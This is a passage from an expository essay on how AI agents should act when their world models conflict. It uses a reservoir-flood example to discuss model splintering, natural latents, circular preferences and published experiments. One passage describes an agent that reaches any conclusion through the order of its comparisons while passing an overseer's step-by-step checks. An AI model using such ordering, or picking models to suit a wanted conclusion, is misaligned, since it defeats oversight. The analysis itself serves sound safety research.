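One reply to de Blanc is that some agents never go through an ontological shift. If the designers write the agent's prior, meaning its starting probabilities for all the ways the world might be, in the same ontology as its utility function, then learning changes only the probabilities and the utility function always applies. When the agent meets evidence that its designers did not foresee, it either explains the evidence in its original terms or, if those terms are too limited, becomes more and more confused.

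For instance, an agent that has terms only for rainfall and river level can represent wet soil indirectly, as a large total of rain over the past thirty days, and so predict its effects. An agent whose prior considers only the current day's rain can't do this, so it will never find out why its forecasts go wrong after every wet month.

The reply is correct about agents built this way. But a utility function can still apply after it has stopped matching what its designers intended, so the goal would be defined but might be wrong. The reply also doesn't help the reservoir agent much, because P and S have separate ontologies. The designers could put both into one prior as rival hypotheses, but they would then have to find common terms for describing the outcomes, which is the problem de Blanc was trying to solve.

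### Model splintering

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for a related problem, in which an idea that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous in a better one. He represents a model as

M = {F, E, Q}

where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments in which the model is meant to hold, and Q is a probability distribution over those environments. For an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. The environments are those with ordinary temperatures and pressures, and Q reflects the gas law, so that any three of the features determine the fourth.

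A refinement M* = {F*, E*, Q*} covers at least the same environments and does at least as well in them. A map q links each refined environment to the old one it looks like without the new features. For example, the van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by accounting for the type of gas, so the single old environment "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on.

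To carry a reward function R over to the refined model, the agent needs a new function R* that agrees with the old one wherever the old one applied:

R*(e) = R(q(e))

Often several functions satisfy this equation but give different values in environments that the old model did not cover. If more than one of them is a natural extension of the old goal, the goal has splintered.

The reservoir operator's goal of avoiding floods could splinter like this. Suppose that on every night in the record, the river rose above 5 metres exactly when water entered the streets, so the old model had one feature, "flood", with a loss of 100. A refined model has two features: r is 1 if the river is above 5 metres, and w is 1 if there is water in the streets. The loss

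100 × (α × r + (1 − α) × w)

agrees with the old one on every recorded night, whatever number between 0 and 1 one chooses for α. The town then builds a flood wall. On a night when the river reaches 5.5 metres and the streets stay dry, the loss is 100α, which could be anything from 0 to 100. No amount of data from before the wall can determine α. Somebody has to remember that the goal was about the streets.

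More detail does not always splinter a goal. If the town had never built the wall, r and w would have kept occurring together, and the choice of α would have made no difference. The definition depends on the word "natural", which has no exact meaning here. Without that word, almost any refinement would count as splintering, because a rule such as "avoid floods, except on one Tuesday next year" also fits the whole record. So it is better to treat splintering as a matter of degree.

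An agent can also miss a splintering by changing its model in small steps. Suppose it learned its goal from the old nights but records only the river's level. After the town builds the wall, the agent keeps treating every night above 5 metres as a flood. When it later gains a feature for water in the streets, penalising a high river seems the only natural way to continue because it has done so for months. If it had compared the newest model directly with the nights on which it learned the goal, it would have found two candidates for what to penalise, a high river and water in the streets. An agent should therefore go back to the original goal each time it changes model.

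Armstrong thinks a splintering is a good time for the agent to become more cautious or to ask people what they meant. P and S don't quite fit the formal definition, because each is better in some weather, so neither refines the other. But including the set E in the definition of a model helps when models are used piecemeal, because the designer must then specify where each one is supposed to work.

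### Natural latents

It would help to know in advance which concepts will survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about this. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, as P might use soil moisture to explain the flow in streams. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. The theorem uses two conditions:

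- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each observation is enough by itself to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is "natural". The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. We can work it out from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about how molecules move in one portion from the detailed motion of molecules in a distant one.

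Suppose that two models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell show that the first model's latent is natural if and only if every such latent the second model could use would determine it.

The proof uses mediation, which requires any information shared by X₁ and X₂ to pass through the second model's latent. If the first latent is redundant, each observation alone contains all the information about it, so that information must also pass through the second latent. The converse holds because X₁ and X₂ each trivially satisfy mediation, so the second model could use either one as its latent. A concept that can be recovered from every possible latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

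In the reservoir example, let X₁ and X₂ be the flows in two neighbouring streams, and suppose that soil moisture is natural over them. If S gives the same probabilities as P for both flows and fully explains the link between them, whatever S uses to explain that link must determine the soil moisture, even though S has no term for soil. If moisture in the banks also follows moisture in the catchment, the operator could use S to work out whether the banks are in danger.

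Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side was more common in the first. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem's approximate version then implies that any model that explains the link between the batches by the coin's exact bias can recover the more common side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

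The exact bias carries over less well. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates that, with two equally long runs of observations, the second run contains about half a bit of information about the bias that the first does not, however long the runs are. Doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit. So a goal stated in broad categories, such as whether the soil can absorb another 50 mm of rain, may carry over better than one that depends on an exact figure, though it will still be uncertain near the boundary between categories.

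Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about the chosen observations, though they may disagree about everything else. P and S give different probabilities for tonight's river level, so the theorem guarantees nothing about concepts that depend on that level. It could apply to the streams on an ordinary day, if the two models agreed about them.

A goal can also fail to carry over between models that nearly agree. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel with a million random input bits and a million output bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input exactly, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. The relative entropy between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but the first agent's natural latent contains all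 million bits, and the second agent's is empty.

One could reply that these two agents disagree about something fundamental, and that their concepts ought to differ. A commenter on the same post suggests that a sensible agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each, rather than average them into one set, and try to find out which hypothesis was right. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out that agents whose predictions differ could in principle resolve the disagreement by experiment. This is good advice for the reservoir agent if it has a test that will finish before the flood.

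*A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* also gives a partial result for models that disagree. It shows that the redundancy error under a weighted mixture of distributions is at least the weighted average of the errors under each one. If the agent gives P a weight of 0.1 and S a weight of 0.9, a quantity with a redundancy error of 0.01 bits under the mixture has an error of at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 bits under P and about 0.011 bits under S. An operator could use this to choose the terms of a goal. For example, whether the river has passed 5 metres is a good candidate if a gauge and a camera would each show it, whichever model is right about the storm.

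### Agents that keep changing models

Discussions of ontological shift mostly describe a single replacement of an old model by a better one. An agent in piecemeal use changes ontology every time it changes model, perhaps several times a night, so small translation errors can build up. Suppose the agent in de Blanc's corridor has the goal of standing on old square 2, and repeatedly translates that goal into the five-square model and back, each time starting from the latest version. By de Blanc's figures, after ten round trips old square 2 has a value of 0.47 and old square 3 has a value of 0.45, so the goal hardly distinguishes them any more. The goal of standing at the right end stays almost unchanged, because the agent can see when it is there.

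The agent can avoid this drift by always translating from the original goal. But switching models causes another problem even if every translation is perfect. Suppose model A ranks x over y, while model B ranks y over z and z over x. Each ranking is consistent, but an agent that uses A to compare x with y and B for the other two pairs prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

A sensible rule for piecemeal use can produce this circle at the reservoir. Say that in the decades of records behind S, the gates were always either shut or fully open. The operator therefore tells the agent to use S to compare holding the water with a full release, and P for any comparison that involves a partial release. With the losses in the original table, the results are:

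| Comparison | Model | Predicted losses | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold or full release | S | 0 or 30 | Hold |
| Full or partial release | P | 10 or 35 | Full release |
| Partial release or hold | P | 35 or 100 | Partial release |

An agent that reviews its decision through the night, comparing the current gate setting with one alternative at a time, could go round this circle indefinitely. Suppose each change of setting loses 1 unit through wasted water and wear. The agent moves from a partial to a full release for an apparent gain of 25, then to holding for 30, then back to a partial release for 65. The apparent gains add up to 120, but the agent is back where it started and has lost 3 units. Economists call an agent with such preferences a money pump, because someone could charge it for every step.

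If the agent makes only one pass through the options, comparing two actions and then comparing the better one with the third, it always chooses the action it considers last. It ends with a partial release if it starts by comparing holding the water with a full release, with holding if it starts with the two releases, and with a full release if it starts with a partial release and holding. The first section described an agent that picks its model to suit the conclusion it wants. Here the agent follows a fixed rule but can still reach any conclusion by choosing the order. An overseer who checked each comparison would find that the agent had used the correct model every time.

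### Possible remedies

The designers could define the agent's values in one fixed model. The agent would then translate the predictions of P and S into that model's terms before scoring them. De Blanc suggests something similar, in which a programmer specifies a utility function for one understandable ontology and a program translates it into all the others before anyone turns the agent on. This would give the agent a defined goal at all times, but it would not break the circle, which comes from conflicting predictions. In the table above, flood damage and wasted water already mean the same thing under both models.

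To avoid circular preferences, the agent has to give each action a single score that stays the same whichever alternative the action is compared with. Expected loss works if the models' probabilities stay the same from one comparison to the next. The worst-case rule also works, since each action has only one greatest loss. Minimax regret avoids cycles only if the agent calculates regret over the full list of actions. Suppose the losses under three models are 0, 1 and 2 for action a, 1, 2 and 0 for action b, and 2, 0 and 1 for action c. Over the full list, the actions tie, with a greatest regret of 2 each. But if the agent compares them in pairs, b beats a, c beats b and a beats c.

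The drawback of a fixed value model is that the agent gives no weight to anything the model leaves out. If the value model has terms only for the river and the stored water, the agent will ignore the banks, however clearly P predicts that they will slip. People therefore need to be able to add terms. Adding a term is itself a small ontological shift, but the operator chooses when it happens, and people who know what the goal was for are present.

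A fixed value model also needs reliable translations of its terms into each world model. The operator and the engineers could agree in advance on a written definition of what counts as a flood or a saturated bank in each one. If a model has no counterpart for a term, as S has none for the banks, the definition should record the gap so that the agent does not treat a missing prediction as a prediction of no harm. Natural latents can help check some of these definitions, by testing whether two separate instruments would give the same answer. Even with a perfect definition of "flood", the models may disagree about whether one will happen, and the translations should keep that disagreement visible. A method like de Blanc's, which adjusts the translation until the models match, could hide it.

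The agent could also defer to people whenever its goal splinters or its models rank the actions differently. This is probably the best way to find out what α should be after the town builds its wall, since the answer depends on what people care about. Sometimes, though, people won't have an answer yet. "Honour" once seemed to be a single thing, but people now distinguish between reputation, personal integrity, keeping one's word and more. Nobody could have learned the correct way to apply the concept after that split by asking someone from an earlier century more questions. In such cases people have to make a decision, and the agent should not treat their first reaction as a report of something they already knew.

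The agent can also lead people into the same circular choices. If it asks an engineer to choose between holding and a full release and shows only S's forecast, the engineer will reasonably choose to hold. If it then asks about the other two pairs and shows P's forecasts, the engineer's answers will match the table. The agent should show all the actions and both models' predictions together, and ask for one decision.

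## Experiments on AI systems that hold conflicting models

An agent can show an engineer two forecasts only if it can tell its two models apart. The reservoir agent can do this easily because P and S are separate programs. But a single neural network may base its predictions on several conflicting rules that nobody wrote down, and its developers can find those rules only by experiment.

### Networks that predict orbits

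Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts the orbits of planets had learned a single law of gravity. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, then trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

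In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already used forces to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn to output them. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest badly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, applied it to five new samples, and had a program search for the formula that best summarised its predictions in each sample. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

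The experiment is good evidence that the network had no single law of force that it could apply to a new task, but weaker evidence that it had several contradictory laws. One of the five formulas makes the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which always lies between 0.54 and 1. Two others have the same narrow range, whereas Newton's force falls by a factor of 100 when the distance grows tenfold. These formulas look more like failed fits than rival theories. A program that summarises poor predictions will also tend to find a different formula in each sample, whether or not the network has several laws.

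The same researchers got a clearer result with the board game Othello. They trained networks on move lists from 20 million games, and the networks' top predicted move was legal about 90% of the time. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. A flood model could similarly learn to treat two soil states as one because they led to the same river levels in training. This would do no harm until a decision depended on the soil itself, as when the operator wants to keep the banks from slipping.

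*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval a random code, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. After training, Liu and colleagues could recover positions from the network's codes with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

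They then trained new networks on exact coordinates for a single planet and varied how many past positions each network could use. To see what each network had learned, they looked for simple readouts of its internal activity that matched either the force on the planet or the shape of its elliptical orbit.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
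| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with a short memory represented the force, as Newton did, while those with a long memory represented the whole ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had done before him. The long-memory networks also predicted better, because noise in any one position affected them less. A developer who chose a network by accuracy would therefore pick one that represented forces less well.

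Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses for a lone planet, so here the two accounts conflict at most in how they describe the orbit. The readouts show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it, and researchers have to know in advance what to look for. A score of 0.9 for the other quantity suggests that each network contains a rough version of both.

### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

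Conflicts are easier to study in language models, because an experimenter can create one by giving the model a document that contradicts what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several such experiments, which gave very different results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In 47% of cases, the models kept the answer they had learned. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that supported a different answer, and the models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, since replacing a name can leave a passage that no longer makes sense.

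The number of documents also affects whether a model keeps its learned answer. When Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages, models kept it less than 3.6% of the time. The task should also affect which source a model relies on, but models don't always respond to it correctly. Sun and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, questions that it was meant to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible document contradicted what it had learned.

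These figures measure which answers the models gave, not how often they detected a conflict, since a model may follow a document without comparing it with anything else.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that Marjanović and colleagues found in 2024 that models were harder to persuade about facts that change or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted models' resistance better than how well known it was. One might expect models to give way most easily on such facts, because their training data contain several answers. Models should be easier to persuade about facts that change over time, since a new document is likely to be more up to date than the training data.

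Researchers have tried to control which source a model relies on. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) notes that current methods favour either the document or the model's memory and cannot adapt the balance to the case. At the reservoir, this would be like always following P or always following S. Another approach is to adjust the parts of the network, called attention heads, that seem to promote one source. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by a different Li and colleagues that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not steer the model reliably.

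Suppose a language model runs the reservoir and reads P's and S's forecasts as text. If P's forecast comes with a page of explanation and S's is only a number, the agent might follow P because of the explanation. The operator can test for this by swapping the numbers between the two reports and seeing whether the agent still follows the report with the explanation. Giving the agent both forecasts in the same format is also safer.

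A language model that oversees the agent can have the same problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies models that grade answers against a reference that conflicts with what they have learned. If the operator uses such a model to check the agent, the grader may mark a correct forecast as wrong because it is unusual.

### Asking a model both to verify and to refute

Most tests ask a language model once whether a statement is true. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a system that asks twice. One prompt asks whether the model can verify the statement, and another asks whether it can refute it. There are four possible results, which correspond to Belnap's four values:

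| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | both | true |
| **Cannot verify** | false | neither |

For example, a model asked whether America was discovered in 1492 could neither verify the date, because people had arrived earlier, nor refute it, because it is the usual date in European history. The system repeats each question and stores the majority answer, so that a statement keeps the same value throughout an argument. It then passes the values to a reasoner that uses a paraconsistent logic. Allen and colleagues prove that this arrangement preserves the logic's guarantees, but these cover only the steps of reasoning, so the language model's answers can still be false.

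They tested the two-question method on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two collections: GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, which contains short factual ones. Half of the answers were wrong. Six language models judged the pairs, using three styles of prompt. The score was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles the true and the false statements, with 1 as a perfect score. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the judge gave a verdict of true or false. These are the results for the three larger models:

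| Questions | Score, one question | Score, two questions | Coverage, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| SimpleQA | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |

Across all six models, the score rose by about six points (0.062) and coverage fell from 100% to about 54%. The method also used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and took 2.5 to 3 times as long.

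The comparison favours the two-question judge, because it was scored only on the 58% of pairs it kept. If the SimpleQA scores are roughly the shares of correct answers, and the one-question judge did equally well on those pairs, then it was right on about 55% of the others, which is hardly better than guessing. The whole gain could therefore come from leaving out pairs about which the models had little knowledge. Leaving them out is still useful, since an agent that can recognise such cases can ask for help. But a fairer test would let the one-question judge skip just as many pairs, such as those on which its answers vary most when the question is repeated.

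The rate of contradictions also depended strongly on the model. In one set of SimpleQA tests, OpenAI's models could both verify and refute 59.0% of the pairs, and almost never answered "neither". Anthropic's Claude models gave "both" for 19.6% and "neither" for 30.4%. All these models judged the same pairs, so "both" does not necessarily mean that the evidence conflicts, as a model may find a reason for whichever side the prompt asks it to support. To use "both" as a warning, an operator would have to measure how often that model gives it for undisputed statements.

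The main experiment did not test the paraconsistent reasoner, because the models judged separate statements. Allen and colleagues demonstrated the reasoner on 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules, such as the rule that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. The system derived another 712 statements and had GPT-4o judge each of them. The system found 92 contradictions, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules implied were not addictive. The contradictions did not cause an explosion, and the rest of the statements remained usable.

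The language model found the errors, and the logic kept them from spreading. Keeping the rules and the language model's answers in separate parts might have contained the errors just as well, but the demonstration did not compare the two approaches. The planted errors were also well-known medical facts that had been reversed. A mistake about an unusual drug interaction or a record storm would be harder for a language model to recognise.

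### Ensembles of learned world models

Disagreement between models can also help a planner decide whether to rely on a forecast. One common method uses an ensemble, a group of world models trained for the same task. The models usually have the same form but different parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because each starts from different random values or is trained on a different random selection of the data.

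To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts its results with each model in the ensemble. If the predictions are similar, the agent seems to have enough data to predict the outcome. If they differ widely, it can choose a safer plan or collect more data. PETS, a method that Chua and colleagues published in 2018, simulates many possible futures with its ensemble so that uncertainty carries over from one step to the next.

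Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than it looks, because the members usually share an ontology and most of their training data, and so tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five flood models each typically misjudge a river's peak by 1 metre, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The spread among their forecasts will typically be √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45 metres, but their average will typically be wrong by √(0.8 + 0.2/5), or about 0.92 metres, which is about twice the spread. Even with a thousand such models, the average would typically be wrong by 0.89 metres.

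Copies of S all lack a term for soil moisture, so in a record storm an ensemble of them could unanimously predict a low river even though the ground is already saturated. Agreement between P and S would be stronger evidence because they work differently, although they may still share a mistaken input.

### Two rules for trusting a forecast

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent has enough evidence to trust a world model for one particular decision. The model's general accuracy is not enough to determine this, because a tiny error can change the choice between two nearly equal actions, while a large error about something irrelevant may not affect the decision.

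They also prove that an agent can't always learn from its own record whether a decision went badly because its world model was wrong or because it used a good model badly. Two possible worlds can produce the same record and differ only in what would have happened if the agent had tried another action. Trying that action can help the agent tell the two worlds apart, but collecting more of the same data can't.

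Their rule compares a proposed action with the one the agent would otherwise take. Let S be the predicted advantage of the proposal (not the model S), B a bound on the world model's error in this comparison, and ξ an allowance for error in estimating the advantage. The agent accepts the proposal only if

S − B − ξ > 0

If the predicted advantage is larger than ξ but the margin is not positive, the agent looks for more evidence about the world model. Suppose P predicts that a full release will be 25 units better than a partial one, and ξ is 4. If B is 15, the margin is 25 − 15 − 4 = 6, so the agent makes the full release. If B is 30, the margin is −9, so the agent keeps to the partial release and orders a soil test if there is time.

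The agent can set B from past comparisons in which it learned the real advantage. In the simplest version, it sorts the errors from n comparisons from smallest to largest and sets B to the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The true error then exceeds B with a probability of at most α, provided that tonight's comparison is like a random draw from the same source as the earlier ones. With 99 comparisons and α at 5%, B is the 95th smallest error. With only five extreme storms, the formula gives position six, but there are only five errors, so the method provides no bound. The agent would need at least 19 comparable storms for a 5% risk, and adding ordinary nights to the list would break the condition that makes the bound valid.

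In small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, the rule cut harmful uses of the world model from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues then tested the rule on three benchmarks in which a language agent has to call software tools correctly. A separate language model predicted the results of the agent's actions and proposed changes to those actions. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

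| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B agent | Qwen3-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never accept a change | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always accept it | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Best competing rule | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Always trusting the world model was worse on average than ignoring it, although many of its proposals were good. This strongly supports deciding case by case, because every rule considered the same proposals. The gain from doing so was uneven, however, and on one benchmark the Qwen agent improved only from 76.4% to 79.4%. Tool calls are also frequent and easy to check, so an agent can collect many comparable cases.

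Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, use a threshold that does not need past comparisons. Their method, SDI (Sibling Disagreement in Imagination), trains simulated robots that have both a learned policy, which acts immediately, and a planner, which searches for a better sequence of actions in the world model. After the planner has found its best sequence, SDI simulates that sequence and the policy's own sequence four more times each. Let g be the average advantage of the plan and s the standard deviation of the policy's four results. The robot follows the plan only if

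g > 2s

If the policy's simulated results have a standard deviation of 3, for instance, the plan has to be better by more than 6. The fresh simulations are important because the planner is likely to have picked a sequence whose first results were lucky, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. SDI also uses disagreement to guide exploration. Early in training, it rewards the policy for reaching states where different actions lead to very different predicted results.

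On three tasks that require precise movements, robot policies trained with the threshold succeeded 53% of the time when acting alone after training, compared with 32% for policies that the planner always overrode during training. Most of the gain came from an assembly task, where success rose from 29% to 75%. On another task, success fell slightly, from 53% to 49%.

Tran and Yu also restored 1,800 saved situations and ran each one with the policy alone, with the threshold and with unrestricted planning. The threshold turned 44 of the policy's failures into successes and 13 of its successes into failures. Unrestricted planning turned 25 failures into successes and 31 successes into failures. The threshold therefore helped, but plans that passed it were still unreliable. Even among the tenth of plans with the highest values of g/s, only about 42% did better than the policy when the robot carried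 them out for a single decision.

The weakness of SDI is that all the simulations come from one world model. The value of s measures how much that model's predictions vary, so, as Tran and Yu acknowledge, an error that occurs in every simulation does not affect it. A consistently wrong model can even make the threshold easier to pass. If S predicted a low river in every simulation, s would be close to zero, and a plan to hold the water would need only a slight predicted advantage to override a cautious policy.

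### Checking a language agent against a second model

Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, compare two models of different kinds, which is closer to the case of P and S. Their agent works through a network of connected tasks, each of which is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. A language model chooses an action and predicts which tasks will change. A small neural network, trained on records of what actions really do, makes its own prediction. The system then calculates

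C = (number of tasks that both expect to change) / (number that at least one expects to change)

If the language model predicts that tasks 1, 2 and 3 will change and the network predicts that tasks 2, 3 and 4 will change, C is 2/4, or 0.5. When C is high, the agent goes ahead with the action. When C is moderate, the agent treats the action as riskier. When C is low, the language model has to reconsider, taking the network's prediction into account.

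This measure misses an important kind of conflict because it compares which tasks the models predict will change, but not how. If one model predicts that a task will succeed and the other that it will fail, both predict a change, so C is 1. At the reservoir, P and S might both predict that the river will rise and disagree only about whether it will flood the town, and a check of this type would show perfect agreement.

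Song and Cai report that the combined system completed 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for a language agent that revises its plan as it goes, but these figures come mostly from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini. The real GPT-4o-mini completed every task on the four benchmarks with or without the second model. Adding the second model did reduce the share of wrongly predicted task states from 17.6% to 3.5%, while using about 20% more tokens. On a harder test, which required the agent to navigate a large collection of linked facts, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%. The results with the real model support a modest benefit, mainly in keeping track of the situation.

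The second model didn't have to be very accurate. Song and Cai tried six networks, which predicted between 69.8% and 99.5% of changes correctly, but the combined system's success rate stayed between 76.5% and 78.2%. A rough second model may be enough to make an agent look again. These agents were also simulated, so the result may partly reflect how the simulation represents a correction.

Song and Cai's agent could also rely on the network to correct the language model, because the network had learned from the true rules of the environment. The reservoir agent doesn't know whether to correct P towards S or S towards P. Both of Song and Cai's models also described the world with the same list of tasks and states, so their agent never had to translate between ontologies.

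A more direct test could use the networks of Liu and colleagues. An experimenter could take one with a short memory and one with a long memory, both of which predict undisturbed orbits very well, and then knock the planet off course halfway through. The long-memory network would probably still be influenced by the old ellipse, while the short-memory network would soon be using only positions from the new orbit. The two would make conflicting forecasts based on different internal descriptions. Because the experimenter would know the true path and could repeat the test thousands of times, they could see which rules for handling the conflict work.

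## Observed practice: insurers, a central bank, AI agents and overseers

Insurers, central banks and companies that run AI agents have to act on conflicting models while real money or other people's computers are at risk, whereas experimenters can repeat a test until they learn which rule works.

### What the hurricane models disagree about

An insurer that covers houses in Florida needs to know how likely a hurricane is to hit them. Insurers often buy these forecasts from specialist firms. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) describes how one leading firm, Risk Management Solutions, combines the results of 13 models.

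Some of the models differ only in method. One kind uses the number of hurricanes that reached land in the past to predict how many will in future, while another predicts how many storms will form over the Atlantic and then what share will reach land. But two groups of models contradict each other about why hurricanes were less frequent in the 1970s and 1980s. In one group, the quiet years are part of a natural cycle in sea temperature, so another quiet period will come. In the other, particles in the air, mostly from volcanoes, had cooled the sea, so no cycle will bring the quiet years back. The second group therefore predicts more hurricanes.

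The record is too short to show which group is right. The standard database contains about 300 hurricanes that hit the Atlantic coast of the United States, and only a third of them were major. British regulators require insurers to hold enough money to fail at most once in 200 years, but there are at most 120 years of usable data.

The firm's ensemble is proprietary, so Roussos and colleagues use ten invented forecasts in their worked example. The forecast chance of a hurricane striking Fort Lauderdale in 2021 ranges from 0.61% to 0.92%, so the highest is about one and a half times the lowest.

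The usual practice is to average the forecasts, giving more weight to models that would have predicted past hurricanes well. Roussos and colleagues object that the average hides how far apart the forecasts are. The weights also depend on how one scores past predictions, and firms use different scores that can favour different models. Insurers told the researchers that they distrust the average, and that managers therefore multiply it by a safety factor, which they have no principled way of choosing.

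### The confidence approach

Roussos and colleagues propose replacing the safety factor with a method based on work by Brian Hill:

1. Start with the best-supported forecast, then widen it into a range by adding the other models' forecasts one at a time.
2. Sort the ranges into levels of confidence. A wider range deserves at least as much confidence as a narrower one inside it, because it rules out less.
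3. Rate how much is at stake in the decision, from 0 to 1.
4. Look up how much confidence the firm requires for those stakes. This policy stays the same from one decision to the next.
5. Take the narrowest range at the required level and apply a decision rule to it, such as the worst-case rule.

In their example, an insurer sells one contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale. It has to hold $100,000 in reserve, at a cost of 5% a year, so if the probability of a strike is *p*, the lowest price at which it can expect to break even is

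price = $5,000 + *p* × $100,000

The best-scoring model gives a probability of 0.0070. Roussos and colleagues rate the stakes at 0.75, because the contract is the insurer's whole business but nobody's life depends on it. The firm's policy requires medium confidence for stakes of this size. The narrowest range at that level includes the five best-scoring models and runs from 0.0068 to 0.0076, with the upper end being the worst case for the insurer.

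| Method | Probability used | Lowest price for one contract | Lowest price each for 20 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.0072 | $5,720 | $970 |
| Medium confidence | 0.0076 | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| High confidence | 0.0091 | $5,910 | $1,160 |
| Average, doubled for safety | 0.0144 | $6,440 | $1,690 |

The 20 contracts are so much cheaper because they share one reserve. Doubling the average gives a probability higher than any of the ten models predicts. The confidence approach never goes outside the range of the forecasts, which keeps prices down but offers no protection if all the models are wrong in the same direction.

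The method still requires judgement about where one level of confidence ends and the next begins. Roussos and colleagues first consider setting the threshold for high confidence at eight models, but the modellers doubt the eighth because its makers built it for another region. They therefore require nine, which raises the high-confidence price from $5,860 to $5,910. The insurer can write down the reason for this choice, and a hydrologist or regulator can dispute it, which is an advantage over a safety factor.

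### How large the range should be

Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, points out that most theories of choice with conflicting probabilities take the set of probabilities as given, although its size can determine the result. An insurer using a very large set would have to charge prices that nobody would pay, but if the set is very small, the decision could easily rest on a wrong forecast. In one of Bradley's illustrations, an insurer needs about $10 million in reserve to keep its chance of ruin below 0.2% when it considers three models, and $8 million when it relies on one of them.

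In Bradley's approach, scientists judge how much confidence each range deserves, based on the amount, quality and variety of the evidence, and the people responsible for the decision say how much confidence they need. More research can be useful even if it leaves the best forecast unchanged, because a narrower range may then deserve the same confidence.

The reservoir example shows how much the size of the range matters. As before, S gives a flood a probability of 0.05 and P gives it 0.9. Suppose also that some versions of S with heavier rainfall give it a probability as high as 0.3. The table shows each action's greatest expected loss within each of three ranges, with the lowest figure in each row in bold.

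| Flood probabilities considered | Hold the water | Partial release | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 only | **5** | 11.25 | 29 |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | 30 | **17.5** | 29 |
| 0.05 to 0.9 | 90 | 32.5 | **29** |

The operator should therefore set the required confidence level before the storm, as with the decision rule. If nobody can identify a central forecast or defend a statistical substitute for one, Roussos and colleagues recommend using the full range of the models. The agent is probably in that position when it can't tell whether tonight's storm is ordinary, so it would make a full release. On a clearly dry night, it could start from S and use a narrower range.

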